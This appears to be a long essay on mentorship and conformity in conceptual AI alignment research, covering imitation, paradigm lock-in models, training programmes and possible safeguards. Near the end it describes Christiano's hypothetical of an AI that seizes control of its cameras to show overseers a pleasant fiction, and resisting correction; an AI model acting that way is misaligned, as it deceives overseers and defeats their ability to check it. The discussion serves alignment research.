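The studies may be compatible, because they measured different things at different times. Liénard and colleagues compared papers written before the end of training and asked who kept a career. The other two teams looked at whole careers and asked who became eminent. A scientist might need to stay fairly close to a mentor to get a job, then move away to become eminent, which would fit the idea that imitation is a stage. Alternatively, postdoctoral mentors may find jobs for people who carry on their work, in which case closeness helps a career whether or not the trainee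 has learned anything.

### Changing the subject and thinking for oneself

Xing and colleagues' measures of the distance between mentee and mentor capture differences in topic but not in judgment. A mentee whose mentor explains everything in terms of incentives can move from studying AI labs to studying governments and keep explaining everything that way. The measures would record a healthy distance, even though the mentee still thinks like the mentor. Another mentee can spend ten years on the mentor's favourite question and show that the mentor had it wrong. The measures would place the two very close together because their papers would cite the same work and use the same words.

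Citations have a similar problem, since a widely cited paper can be wrong. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss some abilities, including independent thinking.

The correlations also don't show that moving away from the mentor causes success. Talented mentees may be more willing to leave the mentor's topic, and mentors may give them more freedom to do it. Mentees whose own projects keep failing may keep writing with the mentor because those papers get finished. Xing and colleagues also required careers of at least thirty years, so they can't say what happened to mentees who went their own way early and then left academia. If many did, a large distance from the mentor is riskier than the inverted U suggests. Szegedy's advice has the same gap, though it rests on one man's memory and the study uses data on half a million pairs.

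Finally, researchers in these fields can check their work with experiments, or at least with proofs. A chemist who leaves the mentor's topic loses a knowledgeable critic but can still run experiments, whereas a conceptual researcher may lose the only person able to say what is wrong with the work. It would therefore be rash to tell alignment mentees to aim for a moderate distance from their mentors' topics. Hardly anyone in alignment has had a thirty-year career, so nobody can repeat the study there yet.

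### A better wheel without a better theory

A laboratory experiment published in 2019 shows a case where imitation worked and what it depended on. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, with five tries each, and everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds.

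Such a wheel is faster if its weights are close to the axle, which makes it easier to spin, or if its balance is off-centre, which can give it a better start. The average speed of the students' final wheels rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to about 146 for the fifth, when the fastest possible was about 154. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which of each pair would win. Their scores stayed at about 4.5 out of 10 from the beginning of the chain to the end, so their understanding, at least by this test, did not improve as the wheels did.

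In another set of chains, each student also left a written theory for the next one. The theories didn't make the wheels improve faster. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on questions about that principle than students who had inherited no theory, and worse on questions about balance. Students who inherited a theory about balance showed the opposite pattern. Some students with no theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they ended up with the same uneven understanding, so the inherited theories probably hurt understanding of the other principle by limiting what students tried.

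Each of those theories was right about one of the two things that mattered, but made the other harder to notice. With only two, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. A research question may depend on twenty things, and a mentor's excellent theory about one of them could do more harm than good by making the other nineteen harder to notice.

Other researchers dispute how little the students understood. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment with ninety people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster, but the written theories also improved over the first four people in each chain, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that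 the test was flawed because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them. Olivier Morin, who took no part in the original study, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that learners don't tinker at random. So people in the chains probably improved the wheel while only partly understanding it, and most researchers also work with a partial understanding of their subject.

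Every Lille student could see how fast each inherited wheel had gone, and nobody could dispute the measurement. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, notes that a technique can improve without anyone understanding why, provided that people selectively copy the successful versions. If the previous student's wheels had come with a note saying "I feel good about this one" instead of a speed, the students could still have copied them faithfully, but there would be no particular reason to expect a faster wheel after five students. Mentors and mentees in conceptual research often lack a comparable measure of which work succeeded.

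### When imitation is a stage

Copying without understanding can keep working as long as the situation stays the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about tools and techniques. When the materials run out or the task changes, people often have to know why a technique worked in order to adapt it. The task also changes in alignment. For example, a mentee might have learned from a mentor to study deceptive alignment through argument alone, back when nobody could study it in actual models. A mentee who knew that reason would notice when it stopped applying, instead of continuing to rely on argument alone out of habit.

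A mentee can reasonably copy first and ask later, as Polanyi recommends, as long as they do ask. The mentor won't always have an answer, since they may follow some rules without knowing it. But if neither of them can find a reason for a preference after a year of looking, the mentee should be less committed to it than to one they can defend.

How much imitation helps also depends on what the mentee copies. A mentee who copies a mentor's way of testing a definition can apply it to a question the mentor has never considered, and sometimes use it to argue against the mentor. Copying the mentor's list of promising research directions is less useful, because the mentee can only repeat the list and will need a new one when the field changes.

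Imitation is safest where something other than the mentor can show the mentee to be wrong, and conceptual questions vary a lot in how soon that can happen. A mentee trying to turn an intuitive concept into mathematics will find out fairly soon if the definitions contradict each other. One forecasting how societies will handle AI in forty years could copy a mentor's errors for a long time before any evidence exposed them. It would make sense for mentees to do more of their early copying on questions like the first, even if questions like the second seem more important.

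For imitation to be only a stage, the mentee also needs a way to move past it. Olah suggests that people who lack hands-on knowledge of a field help with someone else's project, because they can learn a lot that way without committing to the topic for years. Imitation is more likely to become permanent when the mentor is the only person who reads the mentee's work and also decides whether the mentee has a job next year. The mentee then sees an immediate risk in abandoning the mentor's views and no drawback in keeping them.

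A mentee could check on this every year or so with a question from Olah's note about how their own taste, or their community's, has been wrong over the last few years. In an empirical field, failed experiments provide plenty of answers. A mentee in conceptual research has to look for arguments that changed their mind, and should be a little worried if all the ones they find came from the mentor.

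## How can a school of thought come to think alike?

A mentee who got all their convincing arguments from one mentor may be mentoring others a few years later. If mentors approve work that resembles their own, the mentees they approve will become the next mentors and approve more of the same. After a few rounds, one researcher's taste could become the standard for judging newcomers across a whole school of thought, meaning researchers who share framings, standards and a line of teachers and students. Nobody has to intend this, and every mentor can believe they are picking the best people.

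In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where a lot of alignment research appears, a user wrote that when people aren't good at assessing alignment research, they may stop aiming to do good research and start aiming to do research that others recognise as good. In the loop the user described, high-status researchers decide what counts as good, so a newcomer gains status by doing the kind of work they favour and sharing their beliefs. The newcomer then helps decide what counts as good.

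The user was building on remarks by Alex Turner, the MATS mentor. Turner suspected that when people in the community talked about taking ideas seriously, they often meant rearranging your life around the goals of its powerful members, and less often meant betting on your own unusual beliefs. He had also several times convinced someone that A was true and that A implied B, only to find that they still didn't believe B, which was unpopular. A person who finds B implausible can reasonably take that as a reason to doubt A again, so this isn't necessarily conformity. But Turner thought that alignment theorists often used words like "deconfusion" to protect their ideas from refutation. If so, little besides reputation would be left to settle such a disagreement.

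Other people in the discussion *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* had noticed something similar. One disliked the average taste of the forum's voters, which they thought leaned towards a simplified version of MIRI's views. Another no longer posted strange ideas as soon as they had them, because they expected a discouraging reception, and wrote that "what was once radical eventually congeals into dogma". Several others said they had better discussions there than anywhere else. The question invited complaints, so the answers show that some regular users felt pressure to conform, but not how strong that pressure was.

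### Two schools of equal merit

An invented example shows when the loop makes a field more uniform. Suppose a field has two schools, A and B, and neither is closer to the truth. School A has 60% of the mentors. A randomly chosen mentor assesses each trainee, and mentors pass 80% of trainees who sound like them and 40% of the others. Trainees who pass become the next generation of mentors.

Suppose first that trainees arrive evenly split between the schools. A trainee who sounds like A has a 60% chance of meeting an A mentor and a 40% chance of meeting a B mentor, so their chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The chance is 0.56 for a trainee who sounds like B. School A's share of the next generation is therefore 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.56), or about 53%. Its majority shrinks even though the mentors are biased, and falls to about 51% one generation later.

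But trainees usually read a field's work before they apply, and they read more of it from the larger school. Suppose they copy each school in proportion to its size, so that 60% arrive sounding like A. A's share then grows to about 63% in the first generation, 67% in the second, 72% in the third and 93% by the seventh.

School A wins only because it started ahead. If B had started with 60%, B would have won with the same mentors. A's growth also requires both the copying and the favouritism. If trainees copied the schools but mentors passed 60% of them whichever school they copied, A would stay at 60%. So it matters a lot whether newcomers form their first opinions outside the field.

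In practice, mentees often choose their mentors. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, applicants may face extra interviews or work tests depending on which mentors they apply to. If every trainee in the example applied to a mentor from the school they already sounded like, 80% of both groups would pass, and favouritism would no longer help the majority. The field could then stay divided for a long time between two internally uniform schools. Choosing mentors this way protects a small school only if it has places to offer, and only until its trainees need a job or a grant from someone in the larger school.

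### How a worse theory can win

Neither school in this example is right. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, the economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) studied the case where one school is. Milton Friedman had argued that a lack of experiments slows the social sciences in rejecting false theories but doesn't stop them. Akerlof and Michaillat found that this holds for unbiased scientists but can fail when scientists even slightly favour people who think as they do.

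In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, scientists follow one of two paradigms, Better and Worse, and nobody knows which is which. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their adviser's paradigm and keep it for life. When a student comes up for tenure, one randomly chosen tenured scientist decides. Students who follow the Better paradigm do better research on average, but luck and skill matter too. An unbiased evaluator would therefore deny tenure to Better candidates with probability α and to Worse candidates with a higher probability, 1 − β. Akerlof and Michaillat call this second probability the field's power, after the power of a statistical test, which is its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis.

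They then add homophily, with a strength of ε. An evaluator's chance of rejecting a Better candidate is (1 − ε)α if the evaluator is Better too and (1 + ε)α if the evaluator is Worse. Similarly, a Worse candidate gets tenure with probability (1 + ε)β from a Worse evaluator and (1 − ε)β from a Better one. If σ is the share of tenured scientists who follow the Better paradigm, a Better candidate's chance of tenure exceeds a Worse candidate's by

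J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

and the Better paradigm's share changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ)

where λ is the rate at which tenured scientists train students. Retirements drop out because they affect both groups equally. The Better paradigm gains ground whenever J is positive, and J rises with σ because more of the evaluators are then on its side.

If power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε), the Better paradigm wins from any starting share. If power is lower, there is a tipping point at

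σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

and the Better paradigm wins only if its share starts above this.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that unbiased evaluators would reject 40% of Better candidates and 50% of Worse ones, and that the bias is 0.2. The test's power is then 50%, below the roughly 57% that would guarantee the right outcome, and the tipping point is about 22%. If only 10% of tenured scientists follow the Better paradigm, about 54% of its candidates get tenure, compared with 58% of Worse candidates, and it slowly dies out. If 40% follow it, the figures are 58% and 52%, and it wins. With power of only 42%, the tipping point rises to about 45%. As the tests get closer to useless, the Better paradigm needs nearly half the field at the start, however slight the bias.

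In the model, the Better paradigm can still recover after losing most of its followers. In the invented field where it is down to 10%, it starts to recover if the power of the tests rises above about 54%. The required power is higher when fewer followers remain.

Entomologists at the University of Chicago saw something similar in the 1950s and 1960s when they put two species of flour beetle in the same jars. One species always died out. The entomologists expected it to be the one less suited to the jars, but sometimes it was the better suited one, because the beetles ate each other's eggs and preferred those of the other species. An earlier version of the paper, Akerlof and Michaillat's *Beetles*, applied the same idea to promotion within hierarchies, where wrong-minded people can end up in charge.

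Akerlof and Michaillat show that the Worse paradigm can still win even if a committee decides on tenure, or if Better scientists are more biased or train more students than Worse scientists. If scientists in both groups train the same number of students, that number affects only how fast a paradigm spreads. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 participants in the winter of 2023–24 and planned 100 mentors for 120 participants in the summer of 2026. In this model, going from about three mentees per mentor to about one would slow the spread of a mentor's views without changing which views spread.

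Conceptual alignment research looks like a low-power field. Even on empirical proposals, researchers in the TASTE project agreed barely more often than chance before they talked to each other, partly because they started from different assumptions. Several kinds of academic reviewers also tend to favour work from their own school.

Akerlof and Michaillat assume that nobody changes their mind, and of their assumptions this one fits alignment least well. They took it from Kuhn, who approvingly quoted Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Turner has written that in early 2022 another researcher's arguments led him to give up his whole view of alignment within two weeks, after he had spent four years building it. If enough people can do that, a small school with better arguments can grow without training any students.

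### Astronomers, economists and surgeons

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four episodes from history. In two of them, nobody had a good test. In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, but it won few converts for almost a century. Within eight years, Erasmus Reinhold had used Copernicus's methods to produce important astronomical tables, but he didn't believe that the Earth moved. Astronomers could explain away awkward observations by adding epicycles, small extra circles in a planet's path, until Galileo's telescopes revealed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus.

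In 1887 a Boston lawyer, Uriel Crocker, argued in an economics journal that an economy could be capable of producing more than people were able and willing to buy. A Harvard professor replied that stating the idea was enough to show it was absurd. Crocker wrote a book, and complained in its last chapter that no professional economist had publicly accepted his arguments. Economists stopped dismissing the idea after the Great Depression and Keynes's *General Theory*.

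In medicine, good tests existed but had little influence on who became a doctor. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of the disease had a death rate 76% higher than those bled later. Later John Hughes Bennett treated 105 patients in Edinburgh without bleeding them and none died, though more than a third of pneumonia patients had died when bleeding was standard. In 1942 a leading textbook still recommended some bloodletting for pneumonia.

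Surgery is the closest case to mentoring. William Halsted introduced radical mastectomy, a highly debilitating breast cancer operation, in the United States in 1892. In 1961 George Crile published figures showing that patients lived no longer after it than after much smaller operations, but in 1968 it still made up 86% of breast cancer surgery. A randomised trial published in 1981 confirmed Crile's result. Trainees had been qualifying as breast surgeons by showing that they could perform radical mastectomies. An alignment mentee could similarly earn a place by skilfully doing a kind of research whose value is disputed.

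Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases because they fit the model, so the cases can't show how often good ideas lose. In all four, the better idea eventually won. The cases don't measure favouritism either. The professor who dismissed Crocker may have had nothing against outsiders and simply been wrongly convinced by the standard argument.

### A complaint from inside psychoanalysis

Psychoanalysts, like conceptual researchers, struggle to find out whether they were right. A patient may improve because of the analysis, or because of friends, good luck or the passing of time. The psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg mentions some of these other causes in the interview *Otto Kernberg on Psychoanalysis and Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy*, where he also criticises his profession for its lack of systematic empirical research.

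Kernberg (1996) argued in *Thirty Methods To Destroy The Creativity Of Psychoanalytic Candidates* that training institutes work against their trainees' individuality and even punish it. Kernberg, who supervised trainees himself, blamed abuses of power, political rigidity, competitiveness and narcissism in this, his best-known complaint about psychoanalytic training. He thought institutes wanted so much control over what trainees contributed that they ended up getting allegiance instead of contributions.

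Psychoanalytic training is what the approval loop would look like in an advanced stage, except that the trainees are also patients, which makes them dependent in a way that alignment mentees are not. Some trainees have objected to practices that prolonged their dependence on their own analyst and on their institute's orientation. A trainee who disagrees with a teacher may worry that the teachers will treat the disagreement as a symptom.

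Kernberg's essay is an insider's opinion, though, and he didn't measure how much creativity the institutes destroy or compare them with other schools. He was also describing deliberate control, while the loop requires only that mentors sincerely prefer familiar work. And the profession wasn't uniform enough to silence him. The *International Journal of Psychoanalysis* published the essay, and he reprinted it in a book on psychoanalytic education twenty years later. But he was already a senior figure, and a trainee with the same essay might have had a harder time.

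### Five people with no radically different agenda

Adam Shimi, who worked at the alignment company Conjecture, thought alignment research had too few approaches, partly because newcomers learned from people who already had one. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that a mentee takes on a mentor's "ontological commitments", the assumptions about what the problem consists of, and then finds it hard to explore a very different approach. He gave no data for this, but it was the reason for Refine, a three-month programme meant to produce conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own.

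Participants were to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they would generate ideas, discuss each one's assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and write the ideas up. He wanted to be a generalist mentor who could see the value in almost any approach, hoping to pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist would.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that the programme succeeded with none of its five participants. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and another felt they had more to learn before working on alignment directly. The participants published around 25 posts between them, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

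Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can) and rationalists (the community around LessWrong). The applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for traits such as the ability to generate ideas and cope with the difficulties of independent research. He thought the programme should have given participants a detailed understanding of alignment sooner, through more exercises and an early effort to find holes in existing models.

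Shimi gave Refine's participants feedback throughout, so a commenter wasn't quite right to say that they had no mentors, unlike SERI MATS mentees, who each had one. But nobody was training them in an established agenda, so if imitating a specialist mentor were the main obstacle to new approaches, they should have had a better chance than most. Refine is therefore weak evidence for mentor imitation, and perhaps slightly favours Shimi's explanation that the participants were too similar when they arrived.

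Even so, Refine didn't fully escape the loop. Shimi's reading list for participants was five posts by established alignment researchers, and he says much of the programme was spent discussing two topics, one of which he called Epistemological Vigilance. Five established researchers had also agreed to look at some of the results and say whether they found them exciting, so a participant with an unfamiliar idea would have had to impress people who had spent years on more familiar work.

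Five people are too few to show much, since a programme that succeeds with one participant in five on average would still have no successes in a group of five about a third of the time. Shimi also came to doubt his goal, because training people to find new approaches leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to someone else.

### Other reasons a field might converge

John Wentworth, one of the five researchers who had agreed to look at Refine's results, later offered an explanation for uniformity that hardly involves mentors. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where the light is. He thinks the field rewards people for working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

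In his example, two newcomers each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If the same thing happens to hundreds of people, most of the field ends up working on problems like Bob's.

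This can happen even if nobody prefers work that resembles their own, because an impartial funder who rewards visible progress would produce the same result. Approval matters later, when people who have turned away from a hard problem keep doing easier work because the people around them act as if it were useful.

Many readers disputed that the field is under a streetlight. One reviewer said that much of what Wentworth describes is correct prioritisation, since a problem that nobody can make progress on may be a bad place to put more people. The reviewer saw most of the post as a complaint that the average alignment researcher has different taste from Wentworth's. A commenter thought it massively overconfident to assume that debate leads nowhere. But even if the field chose its problems well, tractability could still explain why so many people chose the same ones.

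Wentworth's account and the approval loop also imply different things about founders. If mentors mostly reproduced themselves, a field should keep its founders' taste. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported called MIRI a pioneer and said it had suffered from a founder effect and some echo-chamber thinking. But Wentworth says most of the field now works on things quite unlike MIRI's theoretical agenda. So the loop, if it was operating, wasn't strong enough to preserve the founders' taste while new people, money and experimental methods were arriving. The commenter did see MIRI's influence in how people gave up, saying that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed.

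Funding could have a similar effect. One commenter pointed out that work which looks like nothing for years is hard to fund, and that it is hard to persuade others to fund it. Wentworth adds that the head of an AI company has reason to endorse the safety researcher whose views are easiest to reconcile with building the technology quickly. The same people can also both train researchers and fund research. MATS lists Jake Mendel, a programme officer for technical AI safety at the funder Coefficient Giving, among its mentors. A field where mentors and funders overlap has fewer separate opinions about what is worth doing, though Mendel's two roles don't suggest that he favours his own mentees.

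Shared recruitment might matter more than any of these. Wentworth says student effective altruism clubs, full of science and engineering undergraduates, have been the main way into alignment, though the reviewer who defended tractability said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Suppose 80% of newcomers to the invented two-school field arrived sounding like school A for reasons unrelated to the mentors, and the mentors had no favourites. School A would have 80% of the field after one generation. Copying and favouritism together take five generations to exceed that share.

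Self-selection can also make a programme more uniform. A physics PhD student commented on Wentworth's post that the only obvious way into alignment was to apply to MATS, but that this sounded like a great way to end up doing streetlight research. People with unusual taste may stay away for this reason, even if the mentors would have accepted them.

Mentees who get in also learn from each other. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Mentees who talk every day could settle on a common vocabulary even if their mentors disagreed with each other.

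People in a school may also think alike because they are right. Homophily isn't needed to explain why astronomers agree that the Earth moves. In the model, the Better paradigm can take over a field too, and bias speeds this up once most of the evaluators adhere to it. But Akerlof and Michaillat reject Friedman's argument that economists' continued use of a theory is evidence for it, because a worse theory can also take over and stay.

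To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what happened to the people who disagreed. If newcomers already agree with the school when they arrive, recruitment explains most of the uniformity. If they disagree at first and only those who adopt the school's view get jobs, the approval loop is the likelier cause. However, people like Alice may also leave because they concluded that their approach had failed. If dissenters changed their minds while their jobs were safe, and can say which argument or result persuaded them, the school may well have converged on something true.

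## Which safeguards could work, and what do they cost?

A mentee who worries about copying one mentor's mistakes can consult other mentors, write down a view before hearing theirs, or practise on questions whose answers can be checked without the mentor. A training programme can bring in people who disagree, or let someone other than the mentor make hiring decisions. No published trial seems to have compared these safeguards on alignment mentees, so the evidence comes from forecasting, laboratory psychology, AI models and arithmetic.

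### Asking more than one mentor

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) notes that the average of a panel's forecasts is nearly always better than the forecast of its average member, because one person's optimism offsets another's pessimism. But averaging won't remove mistakes that the mentors share, and mentors from one school probably share more of them.

Suppose k mentors rate a mentee's ideas. Each mentor's ratings correlate r with the ideas' true worth, and any two mentors' ratings correlate ρ with each other. If true worth and each mentor's ratings have a variance of 1, the sum of the ratings has a covariance of kr with true worth and a variance of k + k(k − 1)ρ. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the mentors' average rating and true worth:

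r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this result to a 1978 paper by Hogarth. If each mentor's own correlation with true worth is 0.5, the average does this well:

| Number of mentors | Different schools (ρ = 0.25) | One school (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.60 |

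If each mentor's judgments correlate at 0.5 with the right answers and the mentors have nothing else in common, the correlation between mentors (ρ) would be 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A ρ of 0.7 means they also share something else, such as a teacher. In that case, two mentors from different schools are more useful than any number from one school.

A second mentor from outside the first mentor's school can help a mentee more than an equally good colleague of the first mentor, even if the outsider's judgment is somewhat worse than theirs. Adding the colleague raises the ratings' correlation with true worth from 0.50 to 0.54. Adding an outsider whose ratings correlate only 0.4 with true worth, and who shares no bias with the first mentor, raises it to 0.58. The colleague is the better choice only if the outsider's correlation is below about 0.33.

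Nobody knows ρ for mentors rating conceptual ideas. In the studies that Broomell and Budescu cite, experts' judgments correlated between 0.76 and 0.79 in medicine and between 0.84 and 0.97 in sports forecasting. Similar training partly explains such high correlations, but experts also agree when they are accurate. The TASTE researchers agreed so little before discussion that their scores probably correlated only about 0.1. If mentors agree as little, extra opinions would help a lot. With a ρ of 0.1 and an r of only 0.3 for each of four mentors, their average rating would have an r of about 0.53.

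The main demand is on mentors' time. If one mentor can rate thirty ideas in an afternoon, four mentors need four afternoons between them. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports that most of the gain from averaging forecasts comes from the first few extra people, and that averaging with friends may help less than averaging with strangers. A mentee who can get only one more opinion should therefore seek it outside the mentor's circle.

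Mentees can defeat this safeguard by choosing a second mentor they know agrees with the first. An idea that one mentor loves and three dislike also gets a low average, so a mentee who wants a high average may learn to propose ideas that nobody minds. Showing the mentee each rating separately would help. Averaging can also go wrong when people estimate open-ended quantities, such as how many years a problem will take, because these estimates, unlike ratings from 1 to 10, have no limit on how far off they can be. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that experts' percentage errors were occasionally enormous, and that larger panels did worse on average percentage error.

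### Changing how mentors give feedback

A mentee learns more from reasons than from scores, but reasons take longer to give, and a mentor who can't explain a reaction may invent a reason for it. It would be better to say "I don't like this and can't tell you why."

A mentor may also be wrong about why they judge ideas as they do. *Error Parsing* describes social judgment theory as a popular way to analyse people's decisions and give them feedback. Researchers who use it treat a person's verdict as a weighted combination of cues. For a mentor, someone could record several features of fifty ideas the mentor has rated, including whether each uses the mentor's vocabulary, and estimate how much each feature moves the rating. A mentor who learned that familiar vocabulary added two points could correct for it. A doctor could also compare their weights with those that best predict patients' outcomes,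 but conceptual research seldom offers outcomes to compare with. Only the mentor should see the weights, because others could use them to tailor ideas to the mentor's preferences.

Mentees can protect a view of their own by writing it down before the mentor speaks. Nanda advises them to predict the mentor's answer, and they could add a second column for their own. If the two columns match on every idea, the mentee either agrees with the mentor about everything or has no separate view yet. If they differ and the mentor then changes the mentee's mind, the mentee can note which reason did it. This takes a few minutes per idea. But if the mentor praises the mentee whenever their answers match, the mentee will soon write the mentor's likely opinion in both columns. The mentor should therefore commit to an answer before looking at the mentee's, and shouldn't grade the mentee's.

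Hiding the author's name addresses a different problem, which is that mentors may rate people they like more generously. This is easy to do for applications and exercises, but hardly possible for a project that the mentor and mentee discuss every week. It also does nothing about style, and may even make imitation more rewarding, because a mentor can't discount a familiar phrase without knowing that the author has just read all of the mentor's posts.

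Mentors could deal with vocabulary directly by using a rule from Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words*. The rule comes from a party game in which players describe a word like "baseball" without saying it or several related words. Under this rule, two people disputing whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound would have to stop using the word "sound". If one then talks about vibrations and the other about somebody hearing something, they never disagreed. The rule can also expose a false consensus. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say that artificial intelligence was coming within thirty years, and would congratulate each other on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term "artificial intelligence", they might find that they expected quite different things.

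A mentee who says that a proposal "only works if the system isn't reasoning about the real world" would have to describe what the system does without using "reasoning", "real world" or a new word for either. Yudkowsky admits that this is more work than giving a definition. A mentee who uses the term well may still fail, so failure is a reason to ask more questions and doesn't prove that the term is empty.

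The simplest way to cheat is to memorise a paraphrase, which a chatbot can supply in seconds. The mentor can make this harder by asking for the restatement aloud and then asking how it applies to a new case. Tabooing words could also become part of the style that people imitate. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, a list of discussion norms, recommends it, so in a community that admires those norms, offering to taboo a word can itself signal good taste.

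### Questions with answers

Mathematical exercises let a mentee find out they are wrong without asking the mentor. Cooper and colleagues test AI models with 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many about what to do when someone can reliably predict your choice. One expert wrote most of the questions and another checked them all. A mentee could answer a question of this kind in minutes.

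It is less clear how much this would improve their judgment of arguments that have no agreed answer. AI models seem able to do well on questions with agreed answers without judging such arguments as well. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, but Cooper and colleagues found that even the best models were well below the ceiling at judging conceptual arguments. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on their combined index but performed near chance when Baig and colleagues asked it to choose between research proposals, though there were so few proposals that its score could be ten points too high or too low. These tests also differ in difficulty. People may transfer what they learn better than models do, but Kahneman and Klein's work on uneven expertise suggests that people's skill at one task often doesn't carry over to another.

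Applicants can also have another person or an AI tool do an exercise for them. For its summer 2026 intake, MATS offered a "research taste" test in which applicants for empirical research assessed an invented research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis, covers 393 people who took it. A randomly chosen applicant whom mentors later ranked would have a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time. The mentors may have looked at the scores, which would make the test seem more predictive than it was. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and their average score was 64, about the same as the highest tier's. Mentors ranked only three of them, but some people probably cheated without getting flagged. A supervised or spoken exercise would be safer but would take more staff time.

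Historical disputes could test judgment more directly than mathematics does. In his Exercise 4, Olah suggests reading the history of science and asking why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. A mentor could turn this into a test by giving a mentee Crile's 1961 figures on breast cancer surgery and other surgeons' replies, then asking which side had the better case. The mentor would have to remove names and dates, and many mentees would recognise a famous case anyway. The lone dissenter also tends to be right in famous cases, so a mentee could score well by always backing the dissenter. The test should therefore include dissenters like Joe Weber, whose claims about gravitational waves most physicists came to reject.

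Olah's Exercise 2 takes almost no effort. When someone else tries an idea that a researcher has also had, the researcher compares the result with their own expectation. Olah admits that seeing someone else publish your idea can be uncomfortable. In conceptual research, though, the other person's attempt may produce another argument instead of a result to compare against.

Mentees can also make dated predictions, which *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* encourages people to reward. Distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone flipping a coin takes about a hundred resolved yes-or-no questions, or two years at one a week. A mentee can inflate their record by choosing easy questions, so counting only the questions on which they and the mentor disagree would be more informative. The larger problem is that questions that resolve within a year are often about people, so a mentee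 who correctly predicts that three researchers will abandon an approach may be showing that they understand the researchers, not the approach.

### Looking for counterexamples

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a method that applies to conceptual questions themselves. He thinks of a way to train a useful AI that won't deceive people and resist correction, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the AI does both anyway. If he can, he rejects the proposal and tries another.

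In one proposal, an AI predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI then chooses plans that people would rate highly. Christiano imagines a failure in which the AI finds a plan that takes control of the cameras in a way no human can understand and shows people a pleasant fiction. He doesn't know whether this would happen, but it contradicts nothing he knows about the world, and he considers that reason enough to look for a better proposal.

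Christiano adds details to his stories because a contradiction may only show up in the details. In one story, an AI predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. He then realised that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He thought the basic worry survived in a modified story, where the AI uses concepts that are merely unfamiliar to humans. A mentor could create a conceptual exercise with a known answer by giving a mentee the original story and asking what is wrong with it.

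Mentees can use the method on their mentor's proposals without needing the mentor's taste. A specific story about how a proposal could fail is also easier to check than a general complaint that "we can't control what the system learns", which would count against every proposal equally.

But someone still has to decide which stories are plausible. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he knows when a story is compelling enough to look for a new algorithm. Shah's example was iterated amplification, a scheme in which AI assistants help people judge what an AI is doing. Shah thought the general objection that later seemed to change Christiano's direction wasn't fundamentally different from one people had raised early on. Christiano replied that he considers a story plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and that he had probably always been able to tell a story in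 which the scheme failed. Until mid-2017 he had still thought it might work without many big changes. The method had given him a reason to doubt the scheme, but he still had to judge how much it would need to change.

Christiano acknowledges that computer scientists' counterexamples are more reliable, because they can specify a graph exactly and nobody can do that for a story about the world. His standard is also so demanding that it can rule out a proposal that would have worked in practice. A mentee could game the standard by retelling the mentor's favourite story about hijacked cameras in response to every new proposal. A mentee who got credit only for counterexamples might also never learn to propose anything.

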